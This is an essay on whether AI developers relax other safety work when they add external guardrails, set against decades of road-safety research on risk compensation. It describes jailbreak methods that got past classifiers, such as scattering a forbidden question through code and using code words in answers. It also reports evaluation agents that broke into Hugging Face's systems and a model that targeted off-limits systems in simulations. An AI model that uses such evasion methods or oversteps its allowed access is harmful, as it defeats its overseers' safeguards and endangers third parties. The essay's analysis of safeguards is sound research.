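# Risk compensation when AI developers rely on external guardrails

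## What external guardrails do and what safety training does

Companies that build large language models increasingly add external guardrails, which are safeguards outside the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). These guardrails screen requests and answers, and block or reroute the dangerous ones. Most are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into harmful and harmless. They work alongside safety training, which changes the model's own behaviour so that it declines dangerous requests.

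Developers may respond to this protection by taking less care elsewhere. Offsetting means any change in a developer's behaviour that a guardrail causes and that cancels part of the guardrail's benefit. A developer could put less work into safety training, expecting the classifier to catch whatever the model lets through. It could make riskier releases by offering a more capable model, opening access to more people or loosening the rules. Or it could claim more safety than its evidence supports. How plausible each of these is depends a good deal on how external guardrails and safety training work.

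### Two requests through a deployed system

A classifier should block a request for instructions on purifying a restricted chemical for a weapon, but allow a student's question about a household cleaner. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that set the pattern for much of the later work, uses requests of both kinds to illustrate this distinction.

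An input classifier scores each request before the model answers, and it will probably block a plainly worded weapons question. Suppose the sender disguises the question with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past safeguards, and the classifier misses it. The request then reaches the underlying model, which is the trained model without its external guardrails. Its safety training may lead it to decline. If the jailbreak defeats the training too, the model starts to answer, and an output classifier is the last check. In Sharma and colleagues' design, this classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. The user may already have read the beginning by then.

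A service can refuse a flagged request. Some services instead use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Its classifiers check every request, and Anthropic tells users to expect an answer from one of its Opus models when they ask about offensive cybersecurity or much of biology.

The student should not notice any of this, and usually won't. If the system blocks or declines the harmless question, it is over-refusing. Either safeguard can cause over-refusal, and developers partly choose how much of it to accept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are likely benign but blocks anyway, because a wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through.

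Users interact only with the deployed system, so a developer needs a guardrail-off test, a safety evaluation with the external guardrails disabled, to learn how the model itself behaves. The results can differ widely from those of the full system. Sharma and colleagues found that their system refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with classifiers running and 14% without them. Those prompts were designed to get past the model's safety training, so the 14% does not describe how the model treats dangerous questions in general. With a gap this large, the model's own refusals could get considerably worse while the full system's score barely changed.

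### How developers make each safeguard, and what it costs

Safety training comes late in a model's development. Developers show the model examples of requests with the responses they want, or score its attempts and adjust its weights to make the better ones more likely. The resulting behaviour is encoded in the same weights the model uses for its other tasks, so it needs no second system at run time and adds no delay.

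Safety training can cause over-refusal, but the amount varies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra with a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

The weak point of refusal training is its robustness to attack. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues turn to monitoring because they judge current refusal training not robust enough. Refusal training does improve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a determined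 attacker can make many attempts.

Making a classifier is a smaller job than safety training and easier to do separately. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out permitted and forbidden categories. A language model without refusal training then writes both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they use a model to generate new attacks. They add a large pool of harmless text and fine-tune a language model on the labelled collection. The constitution spells out the permitted categories because a classifier that has learned only what to forbid will flag too much.

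The first generation of these classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues note that a cruder arrangement, monitoring every exchange with a second model of comparable ability, could double the cost of running the model. Delay is a lesser problem. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a small input classifier can run in parallel with the main model without delaying the first word of the answer.

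In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from various teams. It did not say what those people had been doing before. Knowing that would help in judging whether work on one safeguard displaces work on another.

Over-refusal can be much worse in a particular field than it is on average. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports scores of 93.18% when an Opus model answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when flagged questions counted as failures. The classifiers probably caused most of the over-refusal that users noticed, because Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports very little over-refusal by the model itself, at least on general policy topics.

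Classifiers also fail by letting harmful content through, sometimes for mundane reasons. One report Sharma and colleagues received looked at first like a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. The cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ as an example

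Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked Anthropic's first-generation design and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a block of computer code and ask the model to assemble them, and no single piece looked harmful to the input classifier. An attacker could also have the model write in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, and the output classifier, which saw only the answer, would let it pass. Both tricks worked because the classifiers checked the question and the answer separately. The researchers therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. Serious breaches per attempt fell by about half, and compute use rose by 50%.

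To bring the cost down they split the work into two stages. The first is an activation probe. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers, its activations, which it would normally use once and discard. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the activations at one token, w and b are numbers that the developers fit in training, and σ converts the result to a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The model has already computed a, so the probe adds very little computation. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe still counts as an external guardrail, because developers can add or remove it without changing the model's weights, but it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

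Training such a probe takes some care because the labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to classify a conversation while it is still in progress. A harmful conversation may open with an innocent paragraph, and a naive training objective would push the probe to score that paragraph as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a window of 16 tokens and weight the training penalty towards the places where the probe's harm scores are highest. This weighting puts almost no penalty on an innocent opening and a heavy one on a high-scoring false alarm.

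When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's (both taken before σ). The first stage can have many false alarms because each leads only to a closer check. Combining the two outputs also improves accuracy, because a probe and a separate classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

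| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the most solid of these results; Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1%. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but that compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Measured against the post's own implementation of the older design, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The two-stage version without a probe also refused fewer harmless queries than the final version.

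The robustness figures warrant even more caution. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one such vulnerability. But at the rate for the version without a probe, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two, so the count does not show that the final design is stronger. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' failure to find one is evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but it is weaker evidence about well-resourced attackers.

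Google DeepMind's experience with probes in Gemini supports the same conclusion. Kramár and colleagues combined probes with a language-model classifier, which they used in under 10% of cases, and got lower error than with the classifier alone. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

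### Speed of repair, reach of protection

Developers can repair a classifier quickly because they can change it without changing the model. The fastest repairs change a setting, such as a threshold or the rule for what happens after a flag. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and by June 11 Willison (2026) had posted a statement in which Anthropic promised that, starting that week, one group of flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model. Previously, users could not see the safeguard act on these requests. Retraining a classifier takes longer. On June 12 the US government acted on a report of a way around the model's cyber safeguards. By June 30 Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. Rewriting the biology rules took "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*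 (2026), and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

Fixing a problem in the model itself takes more training, which can disturb anything else the model does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues advise against building jailbreak resistance into the model because doing so can have side effects on performance, leaves less freedom to patch, and further complicates the training process. Anthropic's testers found that Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with this largely through the system prompt, the standing instructions that its app puts before each conversation, and was still working on a correction in training.

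A classifier is easy to repair because it is separate from the model, but for the same reason it protects only the service that runs it. Anyone who has the weights, whether through theft, an open release or a job at the developer, can run the model without the classifier. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so its effects are present in every copy, although someone who has the weights can try to remove those effects with further training.

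In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Without them, prevention depended more on the model's own behaviour. Training can change that behaviour. In simulations that OpenAI modelled on the incident, again without cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

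Developers want both layers because neither is dependable and they tend to fail for different reasons. An attacker needs a prompt that the model will answer and the classifiers will miss, but disguising the prompt also makes the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Anthropic also uses access controls and offline monitoring, which can catch misuse after the fact. An extra layer adds less protection the more often attacks that defeat one layer also defeat the next.

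## Risk compensation among drivers and organisations

Engineers usually estimate what a safeguard will achieve by assuming that people will behave as they did before. That assumption can fail because of risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected use the safer system in a riskier way. A driver with better brakes might go faster, and a company with a good classifier might release its models more freely. Researchers have argued about drivers for fifty years and have a great deal of data on them, but they know much less about organisations.

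### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published a study of whether these rules had reduced road deaths.

Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes his method. Peltzman had accident data for 1947 to 1972. From the years before regulation he estimated how the death rate moved with income, alcohol, speed, the cost of an accident and the number of young drivers, plus a trend over time. The model was in logarithms, roughly:

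ln(death rate) = a + b₁ ln(income) + b₂ ln(alcohol) + … + ct

Each b is the percentage change in the death rate associated with a 1% change in that factor, and c is the trend over the years t. Peltzman used the fitted equation to project what the death rate would have been without the new rules. He then estimated the rules' effect as the difference between the projected and actual rates.

Peltzman found almost no difference. He was surest of his conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes. Fewer car occupants died than he had projected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and accidents that damaged only property increased. Some retellings attribute a stronger claim to him. In Slate's *Risk compensation* (2021), a critical history of the idea, Tim Requarth writes that Peltzman found a rise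 in traffic deaths after the rules came in.

Peltzman's explanation starts from a rational driver who accepts more danger in order to get places quickly or enjoy driving fast. Peltzman called what this driver wants "driving intensity". A seat belt makes a crash less deadly, so each extra mile an hour adds less risk for the driver than it used to. People usually do more of something they want when it becomes less risky, so the driver speeds up or drives less attentively and loses some of the safety that the belt provided. Pedestrians face the extra speed without the belt's protection, which would explain why deaths shifted from people inside cars to people outside them.

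Peltzman had no direct measurements of individual drivers' behaviour. The abstract of his 1975 monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, describes the evidence only as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

This method depends on an accurate projection. If the equation forecasts badly, the gap between forecast and outcome may reflect error in the equation rather than the effect of the rules. According to Slate, other researchers found that the model couldn't predict death rates in the years before regulation either. Motorcycling was also growing fast at the time, which alone would have increased deaths outside cars. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasts the result with several earlier studies in which belts and the new car designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths.

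### How much of the benefit people take back

Leonard Evans, a physicist who spent much of his career on traffic safety, has a simple way of writing down the possibilities. On his site Science Serving Society he uses the example of a roadside guardrail whose new design should cut a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10%, provided that drivers carry on as before. Call this expected reduction E. The reduction that actually follows is

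A = (1 + f) × E

where f measures how behaviour responds. If drivers don't react, f is 0 and the whole 10% arrives. If they speed up enough to cancel four of the ten percentage points, f is −0.4 and the offset is partial. At −1 they cancel the entire benefit, which is full offset. Below −1 the offset is more than full, and the new guardrail has made things worse. f can also be positive, if the measure prompts people to take more care.

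The offset ratio is the share of the expected risk reduction that changed behaviour cancels, or −f in this notation. It is 40% in the partial case above and exceeds 100% when a safeguard backfires.

A driver can compensate a good deal and still be safer than before. Suppose a driver's yearly risk of death is 10 in 100,000, a seat belt would cut it to 6, and faster driving brings it back up to 8. The offset ratio is 50%, but the driver's risk is still a fifth lower than it was without the belt. The ratio also depends on whose deaths are counted. If the same driver now endangers more cyclists, the ratio for the driver alone understates the offset for all road users.

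Peltzman's theory is compatible with any offset ratio, because how much faster a driver goes in a safer car depends on how much that driver values speed. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a much stronger claim. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk they accept, continually compare it with the risk they perceive, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. A safer car lowers the perceived risk below the target, so the driver speeds up until the two match again. On this view, the offset is virtually complete in the long run, whatever the device, and only measures that change the target, such as rewarding drivers who haven't crashed, can permanently lower the accident rate.

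The standard example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Traffic deaths and injuries dropped sharply at once, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. Wilde argues that drivers felt endangered, took great care, and relaxed once they got used to the change. They probably did respond to a sense of danger, but Peltzman's rational drivers would have done the same, so the episode is little evidence for a fixed target level of risk.

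Vrolix notes that nobody has found a good way to measure a person's target level of risk, which makes Wilde's theory hard to test directly. However, its prediction of full offset can be tested, as can Peltzman's estimate. A finding of 30% offset would contradict both the prediction and the estimate, but not Peltzman's account of how drivers behave.

### Later tests on roads and racetracks

Robert Crandall and John Graham re-examined Peltzman's question in 1984, using data up to 1981 and more controls, including car weight, truck traffic and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

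Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on individual vehicles instead of national totals. He compared 236,000 vehicles that had been in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 by the federal standards they had to meet, allowing for their type and age. He estimated that some 37,000 fewer people died in those four years than would have died without the standards. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, although these should have become more common if belts and padded dashboards had made drivers reckless. The study wasn't an experiment, and people who buy newer cars may drive differently anyway.

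The statistical results are sensitive to how researchers set up the analysis. One careful economist has reported results both for and against offsetting, so neither result deserves much confidence. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. In the early 1990s, Garbacz reported offsetting in New Zealand between 1960 and 1985 and in American data for 1987.

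Seat-belt laws give a cleaner test of risk compensation than rules on car design, because they start on a known date and quickly change what many drivers do. Britain's law took effect on 31 January 1983. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984 and found that casualties among car drivers had fallen by 23%. They also estimated that deaths had risen by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, but left open whether risk compensation caused those increases.

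William Evans and John Graham found a similar pattern in the 50 American states between 1975 and 1987. Seat-belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers would have predicted from the number of people who started wearing belts, so Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, they estimated that deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Most people killed on American roads were car occupants, so an 8% fall in their deaths represented more lives than the same percentage would in the other groups.

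Much of this research has to allow for the possibility that people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would make belts look less useful than they are in a simple comparison. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) addressed this by using yearly figures for belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997 and looking only at the changes that the laws had produced. A law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points if police could enforce it only after another offence, and by about 22 points if they could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Higher use reduced total deaths, though by considerably less than the US government's road safety agency had assumed, and the study found no significant increase in deaths among people outside cars.

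That is good evidence against large harm to pedestrians. It is weaker evidence on whether drivers took extra risks only with their own lives, because those risks would show up as a smaller benefit to occupants. The benefit was smaller than the official estimate, and compensation is one of several possible explanations.

Researchers in Canada studied the effect of a seat belt law by watching how people drove rather than using death statistics. They compared Newfoundland, which introduced a law, with Nova Scotia, which had none. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and barely changed in Nova Scotia, according to the encyclopedia article *Risk homeostasis*. The researchers recorded speed, the gap to the car in front, turns across oncoming traffic and behaviour at amber lights, before and after the law, and found no sign that Newfoundland's drivers had become less careful. This is probably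 the most persuasive null result on seat belts, because so many people changed their belt use at once and the researchers measured the behaviour that the theory is about. However, the data would not show some changes, such as a tired driver setting out on a trip he would otherwise have put off.

ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a smaller Dutch study that suggests the opposite. An experimenter asked people who habitually refused to wear seat belts to put one on and drive on public roads. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they did unbelted. Both results could be right, because people who have refused belts for years may be unusually keen on risk, and an average over a whole province could easily hide the change in their driving.

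Compensation seems to depend on the kind of safeguard. Several studies that Vrolix reviews found more compensation for measures that help drivers avoid an accident than for measures that protect them during one. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working at every hard stop and learn how much later they can brake, but they get no such feedback from an airbag until it goes off. A 2004 study cited in *Risk homeostasis* found that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes between vehicles by 18% but were associated with a 35% increase in cars running off the road. Riskier driving might explain the increase, but so might drivers swerving too hard in cars that can now steer while braking.

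The clearest evidence of risk compensation among drivers comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied it in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) because racing officials record every accident, which gives much finer data than national totals. They related the number of accidents to how safe the cars had become and found strong support for the idea that drivers race more recklessly in safer cars.

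Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) studied a head and neck restraint that NASCAR made compulsory in 2001, after the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash. In the passage that Econlib quotes, they report that the restraint almost eliminated serious injury to drivers, while accidents per race increased. The extra accidents therefore fell far short of cancelling the drivers' own gain in safety, even in a sport where people are paid to take risks. Racetracks were also starting to install energy-absorbing walls in those years, so the restraint may not have caused the whole drop in injuries.

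Racing drivers are also unusual because a little more speed can win them a race. Before the restraint was introduced, the danger of a crash was one of the main things keeping them from driving faster. A commuter who drives more recklessly saves a few minutes at most. In other fields too, people who have been giving up something valuable for safety have more reason to compensate when the danger falls.

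### The case against the theory

Critics argue that the effect is usually small and that people have cited it to block measures that would have saved lives.

In the Slate article, Requarth says that tests of risk compensation usually produce ambiguous results, or the theory fails badly. He accepts that individuals sometimes adjust their behaviour. In one laboratory study, people wearing a bicycle helmet took more risks in an on-screen balloon-inflating game than people wearing a baseball cap. But this result does not show that helmets cause more injuries than they prevent.

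Requarth's political argument draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who identified a recurring argument against reform that he called the "perversity thesis", the claim that a well-meant measure will worsen the problem it was supposed to solve. Requarth's main example is motorcycle helmets. In 1975 California was the only American state without a compulsory helmet law. Motorcycle associations campaigned against the laws, 28 states repealed theirs, and deaths rose steeply. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, health authorities hesitated to recommend masks, partly because they feared that wearers would neglect other precautions. Requarth thinks this hesitation probably led to more deaths.

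Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau tested the same fear against randomised trials in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020). They found six trials, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents, in which researchers gave some groups masks and also recorded hand washing. Masks didn't reduce hand washing in any of them, and in two trials the people with masks reported washing their hands more often. The reviews they cite on bicycle helmets, circumcision to prevent HIV and vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, also found little or no compensation. They conclude that the idea of risk compensation has probably done more harm than the behaviour itself. They also cite the epidemiologist Barry Pless, who in 2016 called the theory a dead horse that no longer needs beating. Pless published a correction the same year because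 he had misquoted the balloon study, but the correction doesn't affect his main argument.

Trials of HIV-prevention pills show why some of these null results are weaker evidence than they look. Across four trials, people who received the pills were about as likely to catch syphilis as those who didn't (a ratio of 1.08, with a margin of error from 0.98 to 1.18). But participants in a placebo-controlled trial don't know whether they are protected, so they have little reason to change their behaviour. Such a trial can't show what people do when they know they have the real drug. The mask trials don't have this problem, but they weren't designed to study risk compensation, and much of the hand-washing data was self-reported.

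Mantzari and colleagues concede that driver safety is still one of the most contested areas, and that partial compensation may occur there under some conditions. They also note that observational studies report compensation more often than experiments do, which is a reason to discount many of the road studies above, including some that found an effect.

The defenders' best reply is that the theory requires only partial offset, while critics often attack full offset. David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, draws a comparison on Econlib with the law of demand. People buy more of something when its price falls, but not necessarily so much more that they spend as much as before. He also argues that getting somewhere sooner is a benefit that should be counted alongside deaths and injuries. Requarth, who is on the other side of the argument,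 similarly says that masks, vaccines and rapid tests are partly meant to let people do more while society stays safer.

A safeguard may be meant to allow some extra risk-taking, as long as total harm still falls. With most consumer safety measures, total harm probably does fall. The critics' evidence is strong enough to reject a general presumption that safeguards backfire, and anyone who claims that a particular safeguard has backfired should have to show it. But we can't use that evidence to predict how a business will behave when it gains a great deal by taking more risk.

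### Hedlund's conditions and an AI developer

James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher who reviewed the evidence in a lecture in 2000, concluded that how likely people are to compensate depends on four conditions. They have to notice the safety measure. It has to affect them, for instance by changing how much danger they feel. They need a motive to change their behaviour, and they need enough control over the situation to do so. Hedlund had drivers and other individuals in mind, but the conditions are simple enough to apply to an AI developer that has just added a classifier to its model.

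The developer will notice a classifier that it built or bought. Its staff will have compared the system with and without the classifier, and they can count the requests it blocks. But executives deciding on a release may see one score for the whole system, while the people who train the model see its behaviour with the classifier off. The executives are probably more likely to feel reassured, because the score they see includes the new protection.

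Whether the classifier changes the developer's sense of danger depends on what the developer was worried about. A developer that feared jailbreaks had good reason to feel safer after seeing how many more Sharma and colleagues' system refused with its classifiers running, but one that never thought its model could help with weapons had no such fear to reduce. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argues, as Vrolix also reports, that people are more likely to react to a measure if they were already adjusting their behaviour to the risk it reduces. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road, for example, will speed up once it is widened. By the same reasoning, a developer that has delayed a release because of concerns about biological misuse is more likely to compensate than one that was going to release anyway.

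Developers have reasons to relax their own safeguards. Safety training takes staff and computing time, over-refusal annoys paying customers, and a delayed release gives rivals a chance to get ahead. Developers also have reasons to be careful, including their reputation and the convictions of their employees, some of whom joined to work on safety. The balance is likely to vary between companies, and to shift within a company in the month before a launch.

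An AI developer differs most from a driver who has just put on a seat belt in how much it controls. The developer decides how to train the model, where to set the classifier's thresholds, who gets access and when to release. A driver can choose a speed but can't redesign the car or move the road. Outsiders can narrow the developer's control, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Hedlund's rule is that people won't compensate if their behaviour is tightly controlled, even if they want to. Requiring the model to meet a standard when tested with its classifier off would be control of this kind.

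All four conditions plausibly hold for a developer under commercial pressure. They make offsetting likely without saying how large it would be.

Feedback probably makes risk compensation worse among AI developers, because they could see the benefits of loosening safeguards long before they see the harm. A driver who brakes too late gets a fright and learns from it. A developer that loosens its safeguards will quickly hear from pleased customers and see fewer complaints about refusals, but the harm it's trying to prevent may be so rare that years pass without an incident.

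### When an organisation has a backup

Inside an organisation, one group can relax because of what another group does. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote about this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 11, 2001 attacks had led to calls for more guards at nuclear sites. Redundancy means having a spare guard, pump or check that does the job when the usual one fails. Sagan argued that adding spares can backfire through common-mode failures, shirking and overcompensation.

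In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if half of the attacks that beat one check also beat the other, 5% do. An extra component can also introduce a failure of its own. Sagan was particularly concerned that each additional guard a site hires might be working for the thieves. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for them, a site with ten guards has roughly a 1% chance of employing at least one such guard.

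A common failure can happen without anyone changing their behaviour, so it isn't itself offsetting. But it means the safeguard was less effective than people thought, and if they took extra risks because they overestimated it, they are less protected against those risks than they expected. For AI systems, the obvious candidate is a disguised request that fools both the classifier and the model's own safety training.

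Shirking happens when each person takes less care because someone else is also responsible. It can wipe out the value of a second check. One careful inspector who misses 10% of faults does better than two relaxed inspectors who each miss 40%, because the pair together still miss 16%, even if their mistakes are unrelated. In an AI company, the people who train the model and the classifier team could each start to rely on the other to catch what they miss, without deliberately deciding to do less.

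Overcompensation is risk compensation by an organisation, whose managers treat added safety as room to produce more, go faster or operate in worse conditions. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, gave ships' radar as an example in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Before radar, prudent captains slowed down or waited in fog. Radar let them detect other ships and keep up their speed and schedule, which owners liked. But at that speed they had less time to react when they misread the screen or another ship turned unexpectedly, and sailors came to speak of "radar-assisted collisions".

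The liners Andrea Doria and Stockholm collided off Nantucket in 1956 although each had detected the other on radar. The Andrea Doria was in fog, and its captain had slowed only from about 23 knots to just under 22. Fifty-one people died. He probably would have gone slower without radar, but we can't infer from one collision whether radar made shipping more dangerous overall. That would require knowing how many collisions it prevented and how much more sailing in fog it encouraged. Perrow's main point, about who gained from the speed and who pressured captains to maintain it, seems right whatever the overall effect was.

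The space shuttle Challenger shows how confidence in a backup can influence a decision. Each of the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets consisted of segments, and at each joint two rubber rings, the primary and secondary O-rings, kept hot gas from escaping. The secondary ring was meant to be a backup. By the end of 1982 NASA had recognised that it couldn't rely on the secondary ring, because pressure at ignition bent the joint and could prevent the ring from sealing. The agency removed the joint from its list of redundant parts, but many engineers and managers still treated the secondary ring as a backup.

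On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch on January 28, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying in the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had got past primary O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. The company's managers overruled the engineers after a private discussion. One reason they gave NASA was that the secondary ring would seat if the primary one didn't. The temperature at launch was about 36°F (2°C). Cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap, and both rings in the joint were equally cold. The joint failed and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

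The common failure is clear enough here, but the overcompensation is harder to establish. The joint always had two rings, so there is no earlier single-ring period to show whether NASA was more cautious without the second. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years on the case, thought the people involved had gradually come to see damage to the rings as normal and didn't believe they were gambling recklessly. If she is right, an organisation can take on more risk without anyone choosing to, and asking its staff whether a safeguard has made them bolder may not reveal much.

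### Where the comparison with drivers breaks down

Road safety involves millions of people, so researchers can measure an average response. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Even if compensation is negligible on average, one of those companies could react strongly, and its decision might matter more than those of all the others. The studies of masks and seat belts provide little reassurance about how a single company would react.

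Unlike seat belts, guardrails also have people trying to defeat them. A belt that halves the chance of death this year will do about the same next year. Jailbreakers look for weaknesses in a classifier and share what they find, so the protection a developer measured at launch may shrink. A developer that took on more risk to match that measurement could be left with the extra risk and less protection.

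A developer may also decide to take more risk before the safeguard exists. It may build a classifier because it wants to release a model it would otherwise hold back, whereas people don't usually buy seat belts in order to drive faster. Comparing the developer's behaviour before and after it built the classifier would miss that decision.

The most important difference between drivers and AI companies is who gets hurt. A driver who misjudges how much a seat belt helps may well be the first to die, which limits the risks most drivers will take. The people who run an AI company are in no special danger if a stranger uses their model to attack a hospital's computers or make a weapon. The company may lose customers, face lawsuits or attract regulation, but most of the harm falls on other people. A company could therefore compensate more than a driver would, even if it judged the risk just as accurately.

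When road safety researchers found extra deaths after a safety measure, they generally found them among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, while people inside the cars became safer. Seat belts, for example, protected the drivers, who chose how fast to go. Most people whom a misused AI model could harm have no more say over its release than pedestrians have over the speed of cars.

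## Moral hazard, crowding out and efficient substitution

Suppose a developer puts a classifier around its model and then relaxes the model's refusal training. When tested without the classifier, the new version answers more dangerous requests than the old one did. This result alone doesn't show whether the developer was careless or sensibly cut training that the classifier made unnecessary.

An economist could describe this decision in four ways. Risk compensation is using a safer system in a riskier way, as drivers can do. Crowding out is doing less safety work elsewhere because the guardrail already does some. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully observe the care taken. Efficient substitution is moving effort to a cheaper safeguard while total risk still falls.

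| Description | Facts that would support it |
|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Because of the classifier, the developer relaxed the training in order to offer something it had held back, such as detailed answers on chemistry for all customers |
| Crowding out | Because of the classifier, the developer spent less on refusal training, while its rules and its release plans stayed the same |
| Moral hazard | Other people would suffer much of the harm and can't see how the underlying model behaves, and the developer would have kept up the training if it had to pay for that harm |
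| Efficient substitution | The full system causes less expected harm than it did before the classifier, and the classifier provides that protection more cheaply than training would |

A decision can fit several of these descriptions. A developer might cut its safety training budget because of the classifier, and partly because strangers would suffer the harm, yet still end up with a safer system than before. If the developer relaxed the training only because customers complained about over-refusal, and would have done so without the classifier, there was no offsetting.

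Moral hazard is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the developer would have done if it had faced the full loss. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises the standard theory, which comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. In his model, several people produce something together and share the proceeds. Each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces, so they work less than would be best for the group. The others can't correct this if they can't see who is slacking.

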